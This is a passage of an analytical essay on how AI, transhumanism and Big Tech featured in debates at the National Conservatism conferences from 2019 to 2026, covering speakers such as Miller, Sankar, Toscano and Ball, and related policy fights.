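Readers also argued over whether to work with national conservatives. One compared such an alliance to the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Another expected it to collapse, because many conservative complaints seemed to be about chatbots with liberal opinions, and a chatbot with conservative opinions would resolve them. This reader also thought the movement would follow Trump if he embraced AI. Bannon and Hawley later opposed the White House, which counts against that forecast in their cases, though both had distrusted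 the technology companies for years.

When a reader called Miller a member of the AI safety community in good standing, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed and cited insults in Miller's posts on X. Miller said that X was for influence and persuasion and had different standards from LessWrong. Habryka still found him overly aggressive. By then a gunman had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and Miller answered that shooting people was aggression and posting strong opinions was not. Habryka said he had written before hearing the news and that words could be aggressive too. He had also accused Miller of calling for violence, but Miller said he never had. After a short search turned up no clear example, Habryka apologized in case he was wrong. Another participant thought Habryka's own posts were no gentler.

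The dispute had little to do with ASI, but it raised a practical problem for Miller's plan to use different styles for different audiences, because anyone can read a forum or a post on X. He had explained that he stressed the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage to conservatives and would stress inequality to liberals. One reader asked whether he really opposed transhumanism and atheism, and said that pretending to would be somewhat manipulative.

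Miller answered that he had been an atheist for several decades and was now agnostic. He accepted several kinds of reproductive technology, including polygenic screening, which uses many genes at once to estimate an embryo's likely traits. He was fine with modest, gradual selection or modification to make people "a little healthier or smarter." He objected to replacing humanity with machines, and to transhumanists who had come to despise people as they are. This position is coherent and consistent with his talk. But Rachel Bovard had opened the conference that same day by defining transhumanism as enhancement beyond current human limits. Miller may well be a transhumanist by her definition, though his listeners had no way of knowing it.

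### The other panelists

Nguyen and WORLD both quoted only Miller from "AI and the American Soul", so the session's reputation is based on one of its four speakers. Wynton Hall, who runs social media for Breitbart News, argued that conservatives lacked a message on AI. They did have at least one written program for technology. In February 2025, *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2025) had urged the right to welcome innovation, oppose technologies that undermine human goods, and make the family "a primary constituency of technological advancement". Hall's complaint is fairer if he meant a message that conservatives shared, since one NatCon speaker wanted to outlaw the AI industry's central goal and another praised its founders as heroes within a few hours of each other.

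Spencer Klavan, an associate editor of the *Claremont Review of Books*, had a different worry from Miller's, judging by a book review he published two months later. In *AI and the Divine Test*, Klavan (2025) argued that the clearest present danger was that people, dazed by hype, would forget how precious their inner lives are, rather than that a sentient machine would rule the world. His example was a 92-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT for a love poem to his dying wife. The book presented this as technology unlocking the man's feelings. Klavan replied that people form their thoughts by putting them into words, so a man who hands over the writing also lets a machine tell him how to think.

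Stopping ASI would do nothing about this, since the poem needed only an ordinary chatbot. A machine with no inner life could still take someone's job or escape its makers' control, so Miller's fears would apply even if Klavan was right to dismiss AI as "stochastic autocomplete" that could not remotely approximate human thought and feeling.

The remaining panelist, Jeffrey Tucker, founded the Brownstone Institute, a think tank known for opposing Covid lockdowns.

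### The Need for Heroism

Sankar spoke late on Tuesday afternoon on a panel about the culture wars. He argued that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. According to UnHerd (2025), he also praised the digital disruption reshaping the technology sector. UnHerd placed him among the "dynamists", who see technical progress as a way to rebuild industry and protect national independence from China.

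When the panel took questions, Miller told Sankar that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He called its members globalist, secular, liberal and "feminized transhumanists". He said they wanted mass unemployment and planned a communism based on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). He also said they saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

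Sankar calmly agreed that Silicon Valley was broadly secular and said its people had filled "the God-shaped hole in their heart" with a belief in AGI. Miller had used almost the same image in his talk. Sankar said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but that this "doesn't imply a transhumanist future". He described AI as a tool for enterprising Americans who were "rolling up their sleeves", and as "a uniquely American phenomenon" that could spread American values.

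Sankar reasonably answered the charge of transhumanism by separating the technology from its makers' beliefs. He was less convincing on inevitability. Useful AI certainly existed by 2025 and could not be withdrawn, but ASI did not exist, and Miller was asking governments to prevent it from being built. The claim that AI is uniquely American is also hard to reconcile with the fear of Chinese competition that dynamists rely on.

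Miller exaggerated too. Some executives had forecast large job losses, but forecasting unemployment is different from wanting it. Palantir was also an odd target for him. Because he accepted narrow AI for matchmaking, he had no reason in principle to object to the company's software doing a limited job for a factory or an army. Someone worried about government surveillance would have had a more direct complaint against Palantir.

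Nguyen noted that a careless answer could have damaged Palantir's relationship with the administration. Sankar therefore had a commercial reason to be conciliatory, and his concession about Silicon Valley's religion may reflect what the audience wanted to hear more than his own views.

### Tech and the Future of the Family

Thursday's session was milder. WORLD confirms that the speakers included Toscano, Ball, the child-safety advocate Clare Morell and Tim Estes, the founder of AngelQ AI. Littlejohn, who wrote the WORLD report, was an ally of Toscano and Morell and had produced the February program with them.

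Ball opened by saying that the family looks to the future more than any other human institution. In his remarks, published in FAI's *Coming in for a Landing* (2025), he asked why anyone would go through the trouble of raising a child who had nothing to look forward to. Without belief in a bright future, he said, people would have no purpose left except "procuring our daily fix of dopamine". He also warned that AI might not turn out well. WORLD, which calls him the lead author of the AI Action Plan, quotes him as saying that the future he hoped for was "fragile" and that a tiny error could lead somewhere "deeply wrong".

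Ball was right that pessimism can discourage people from having children, but he overstated it. Most parents in history raised families with little expectation that life would improve. Even if families do need hope, that does not mean AI will justify it. Someone who expected AI to leave children without work or purpose could accept everything Ball said about families and oppose AI for that reason.

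Toscano took a similar position. He said the government justified accelerating AI by the need to beat China and grow the economy, and he took "the message" of this to be "a barren life". He said Americans were being told to give up everything, including a happier future for their children and grandchildren. This was his interpretation of what the policy implied, and no official had put it that way. He also did not say what would happen if China pulled ahead, a question Miller had tried to answer.

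Toscano took his framework from *The Great Transformation* (1944), by the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Polanyi argued that the state, rather than any natural process, created England's market society by siding with a new merchant class against older rights. People then organized to protect what they could, for example through factory laws and labor unions. Polanyi called these two forces the "double movement". Toscano thought AI was producing the same pattern, with Silicon Valley and the government pushing for change while families, churches and workers resisted. He wanted the administration to bring both sides together to negotiate.

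He therefore argued for working with labor unions, which Nguyen described as a formerly heretical idea on the right. Toscano said that unions had long experience of technological change and that conservatives should stop treating them as a "dead weight force for anti-modernization". According to Nguyen, he added that Trump would be remembered as one of the greatest presidents if he united the right and the unions. Toscano may have had a wider bargain in mind. *How Trump Can Save the Future*, a November essay in Compact in which he reused much of the talk, offers the same praise for a settlement between both sides of the double movement.

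In the essay, Toscano also called for a federal working group on technology and the family, a council to bring religious voices into AI policy, and a summit with the unions. On trucking, he wanted a committee of managers, drivers and unions to negotiate time for retraining and contracts that would keep driving "a primarily human craft", even if it took a new form. This leaves room for some automation, whereas Hawley had told the conference that only humans should drive trucks. Toscano also gave a reason for singling out the trade that Hawley did not. Research by his institute found that truckers had significantly higher marriage rates than men in comparable blue-collar jobs. This doesn't show that trucking causes marriage, since men who want to support a family may be more likely to choose the job.

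Toscano claimed that the public was on his side. In a September poll by his institute, voters preferred protecting children from chatbots to advancing the AI industry by nine to one. Few people would choose an industry over children's safety, so the institute's June poll, which concerned an actual policy, is better evidence. Voters opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws by three to one, and Trump voters opposed it by two to one.

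The panelists came closest to agreement on children. UnHerd listed age checks for pornography, phone-free schools and limits on minors' access to addictive AI companions as measures that could attract support well beyond the right. Estes went further and called the AI companies' business model an "unprecedented threat" to the human person. His own company makes AI products for children, so he was also criticizing his competitors.

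The day after the conference, Ball told Nguyen he worried that such practical discussion might not last. Conservatives could have a reasonable debate about making chatbots safer for children, he said, but not if the real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". That is a fair description of what Miller wanted, since he had asked conservatives to treat developers as apostates, but it does not fit Toscano, who wanted to negotiate with Silicon Valley. Ball's own example also suggests that social conservatives were reacting to a product decision rather than waging a religious war. He said they had trusted Musk's chatbot, Grok, until his company added sexualized companions.

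## How prominent AI was compared with earlier conferences

Estimates of how much of the 2025 program dealt with AI differ widely. Nguyen wrote that "nearly half" of the panels were explicitly focused on tech, while Littlejohn, in WORLD, counted two breakout sessions dedicated to AI.

### Counting the 2025 sessions

Part of the gap comes from counting different things, because technology includes smartphones, social media and online pornography as well as AI. Nguyen also seems to have counted generously. Her list covers subjects from schools and universities to the economy, national defense and religion, so her total may include a panel on universities where speakers complained about AI's effect on students. Littlejohn would have left that panel out. Neither writer listed the sessions they counted, and the share remains in dispute.

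The session titles that other reporters recorded suggest a lower share than Nguyen's "nearly half". Two of Thursday's six panels had "tech" in their titles. Of the five Tuesday breakout sessions that reporters identified, only "AI and the American Soul" had a title about technology. That is three of eleven, or just over a quarter. The sample leaves out Wednesday, but by this measure "nearly half" would be right only if most of the remaining panels were about technology.

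AI alone had a smaller share. "AI and the American Soul" is the only known title that names it, and Littlejohn's other session, "Tech and the Future of the Family", also covered phones in schools and pornography. But a count of panels leaves out the plenaries, where Bovard, Hawley and Bannon all brought up AI. Sankar also defended it on a panel whose stated topic was heroism.

The reporters' beats probably affected their impressions too. Nguyen, who covers the politics of technology for The Verge, named Israel and technology as the two topics on everyone's mind. Weigel, a general political reporter, treated technology as a lesser concern.

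### Google, China and censorship, 2019 to 2022

AI came up at the first American meeting, in July 2019. Peter Thiel accused Google of working with the Chinese military while refusing to work with the American one, asked whether foreign spies had infiltrated its AI program, and said the FBI and the CIA should investigate. Google denied working with the Chinese military. Thiel had a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Palantir, which sold software to the American armed forces. He did not object to AI itself. He wanted American companies to build it for the American state, which is nearly the opposite of what Geoffrey Miller asked for six years later.

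Technology is less prominent in accounts of the 2021 meeting in Orlando. The Point's *In This House…*, a dispatch from the second day, describes attacks on critical race theory, Marxism and liberalism, and a panel on the threat from China. The closest it comes to a speech on technology is one by the writer Sohrab Ahmari, who used a dystopia from a J. G. Ballard novel to discuss technocracy, or rule by experts and managers. The dispatch covers only that day, so other sessions may have dealt with the technology companies.

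By September 2022, when NatCon met near Miami, Big Tech was an established enemy. RealClearBooks' *The New Right Takes on Big Tech* (2022) put the campaign against it and against social media "front and center" at the conference. The fullest example is a speech by Ken Buck, a Republican congressman from Colorado, which Stepman, Blair and Trinko (2022), in *7 Highlights From National Conservatism Conference*, summarized. Buck had three main cases:

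- After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Amazon withdrew their services from Parler, a social network popular with conservatives.
- Twitter blocked links to the New York Post's report on Hunter Biden's laptop, and Facebook limited the report's reach.
- Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to avoid the police, after the Chinese government demanded it.

All three are about companies deciding what people may read or say, and none involves AI. Kevin Roberts of the Heritage Foundation more broadly accused much of Big Tech of having become an oligarchy that "pays tribute" to the Chinese Communist Party.

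AI was probably less prominent than "front and center" suggests. Buck's speech was one of the seven highlights that Stepman and colleagues chose, but *What I Saw at NatCon*, an attendee's long account in The American Mind, found a different central theme, that America's greatest enemies were domestic, including the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. In that account, even Thiel talked about "woke" ideology, which he compared to Wahhabism, a strict form of Islam.

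In his 2022 speech, Hawley said that the Bible had taught the world "the dignity of the common man" and accused the "woke left" of trying to end its influence on American life. In 2025 he again defended the common man, this time against AI and transhumanism.

### "High Tech and the Nation", 2024

The first American conference after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was held in Washington in July 2024. Christopher DeMuth, who opened it with Hazony, listed the movement's aims. According to Religion Dispatches' *Persecution, Betrayal, and the Zero Sum Fight for Global Domination*, he hoped that religion, family life and birthrates would recover, that civil violence and antisemitism would stop, and that schools would teach patriotism. That list does not mention the technology industry.

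AI came up in a breakout session, "High Tech and the Nation", which The Daily Signal reported in detail. Kara Frederick, who directed the Heritage Foundation's technology policy center and had worked on counterterrorism at Facebook, told conservatives to offer "our own affirmative vision for AI". She wanted the United States to build its values into the technology it designs for the rest of the world, as a "bulwark" against Chinese language models with socialist values built in. She also proposed a digital bill of rights that would protect families' and individuals' ability "to process and compute as they see fit".

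Frederick gave a religious reason for confidence, saying that human beings bear the image of God and so "we can bend the machines to our will". In 2025, Bovard drew a warning from the same belief. The two positions are compatible, since Bovard also endorsed AI research, but the emphasis had moved from Americans' use of AI to the threat its makers might pose to people.

The other two speakers had older complaints. Andrzej Zybertowicz, a Polish sociologist who advised his country's president, said that social media had damaged both social life and people's minds. He blamed overload, addiction, multitasking, haste and the way the digital world structures knowledge, and thought the remedy was to make real life attractive again. Mike Benz said that NATO was more responsible than Mark Zuckerberg for online censorship and had begun funding it after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. He claimed that NATO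 funded nearly every major participant, directly or indirectly, but this relied on counting the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, as a "military pass-through". Benz also wanted to bring AI "to heel", but he meant its use by the military and intelligence services.

So in 2024 AI was the main subject of one talk in a three-person breakout session, and that talk was friendly to it.

The Daily Signal wrote in 2025 that earlier NatCon conversations about technology had concerned censorship, economic concentration and the effect on American culture, and this record mostly supports that. Buck and Benz talked about censorship, and Zybertowicz about culture. Economic concentration came up less, though Roberts's remark about oligarchy touches on it. The Daily Signal left out China, which Thiel, Buck, Roberts and Frederick all brought up. It also exaggerated when it wrote that the age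 of AI had "seemingly" arrived overnight, since Thiel had talked about AI at the first conference. The new claim in 2025 was that AI threatened people's jobs, their dignity and perhaps their survival, whoever controlled it.

### What changed before September 2025

In the fourteen months after Frederick's 2024 speech, three developments did more than better chatbots to divide conservatives over AI. Better chatbots can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT had already been available for more than a year and a half when Frederick spoke.

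The populist right had attacked Big Tech for years, as UnHerd noted, until Silicon Valley allied itself with Trump during the 2024 campaign and its leaders attended his inauguration. Conservatives who had accused these companies of silencing them now had to worry about the companies' influence on the president. At the 2024 NatCon, Bovard had dismissed "the corporatist Right" as "utterly irrelevant", according to Devlin. In 2025 she warned that new rich allies might take over the movement. On the evening of Hawley's speech, two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump at the White House, a few blocks from the conference hotel. Zuckerberg sat next to the president, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked him for being "pro-business" and "pro-innovation".

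The second development was the fight over a ban on state AI laws, which Woolf reconstructed in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 budget bill, with so little publicity that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. Opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared that the ban would undo a new state law protecting children and that her legislature could not act again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported Trump's vision of American dominance in AI but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens.

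Senate Republicans could have passed the moratorium without any Democratic votes, but Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were among the Republicans who opposed it. Ted Cruz, who strongly backed it, then worked out a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1.

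The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realized "the votes weren't there", and senators who favored the ban had little reason to go on record for one that was going to fail. But the result mattered for NatCon because Hawley and Bannon arrived two months later having just helped to beat the industry in Congress. They had used arguments about states' rights and children that someone with no opinion on transhumanism could accept.

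The third development was reports about chatbots and children. On 26 August, a week before the conference opened, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death. According to Woolf, companies and investors including Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged $200 million the same day to two political committees that would target AI skeptics in the 2026 midterm elections. Hawley had also just announced a Senate investigation of Meta's chatbots. Speakers who wanted to show that AI harmed families could therefore cite recent cases instead of relying on forecasts.

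The White House paid some attention to such concerns. Melania Trump had championed the Take It Down Act, a law against sexual deepfakes, and on the day of Hawley's speech she told technology executives that AI needed "watchful guidance". Not all religious conservatives were hostile to AI. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for caution, but they said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. Miller's call to shut down superintelligence research went much further.

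### Ehrett's account of the failed alliance

In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a June 2026 essay for the technology and society journal The New Atlantis, John Ehrett described the alliance between technologists and social conservatives as already dead. He began with the hopes for it. In February 2025, Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had argued that technology could make family life easier by helping parents work from home, cutting the cost of education and spreading "pro-social" content online. Ehrett called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) the alliance's most ambitious product. In principle, it served both conservatives who wanted a smaller bureaucracy and technologists who were tired of red tape.

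A year later, Ehrett wrote, the industry's priorities were "in the driver's seat". As evidence he listed a new eugenics in Silicon Valley, wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling, and reports of influencers seeking visas meant for people of "extraordinary ability". He also listed AI, on which he thought the public and the government could hardly be further apart. He considered the collapse inevitable because the two sides disagreed about what a human being is. He argued that they had been able to ignore this difference in many disputes about technology, but not in the push to accelerate AI.

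The list shows that social conservatives were disappointed with the administration. It is weaker evidence that the technology industry was the cause, since other political pressures affect policy on abortion pills and visas. The Senate vote on the moratorium also suggests that the industry had more power in the White House than in Congress.

It is even harder to show that the split was inevitable. Coalitions often survive deep philosophical differences as long as their members don't have to choose between them. By Ehrett's own account, these partners did have to choose over AI, and the moratorium helped force the choice. The alliance might have lasted longer if the industry had offered strong protections for children and left the states alone. Still, Ehrett's account matches Bovard's warning at NatCon.

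### 2026: Jerusalem and Dallas

The Edmund Burke Foundation appears to have held no American NatCon in 2026. That year's conference opened on 6 October at the International Convention Center in Jerusalem. The center's notice mentions the nation, independence and national traditions, but not technology.

Israel dominated the coverage. *NatCon's pro-Israel conference hides a deeper split on the Right* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes the meeting in the context of an unpopular war with Iran and growing American disenchantment with Israel. The family was on the program again, but the discussion reported in *At Jerusalem's NatCon, Israel offers a lesson in family* (Lidor, 2026) was about Israel's high birthrate and whether duty or self-fulfillment could revive family life in the West.

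American conservatives kept arguing about AI elsewhere. On 9 September 2026, shortly before Trump spoke in Dallas, a group called Forum held a debate across town on issues dividing the new right. Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*, who appeared with the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, described a data center as an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants". Miller had made much the same comparison at NatCon a year earlier. Smith (2026) gave the win to the critics in the headline *AI loses a Dallas debate*.
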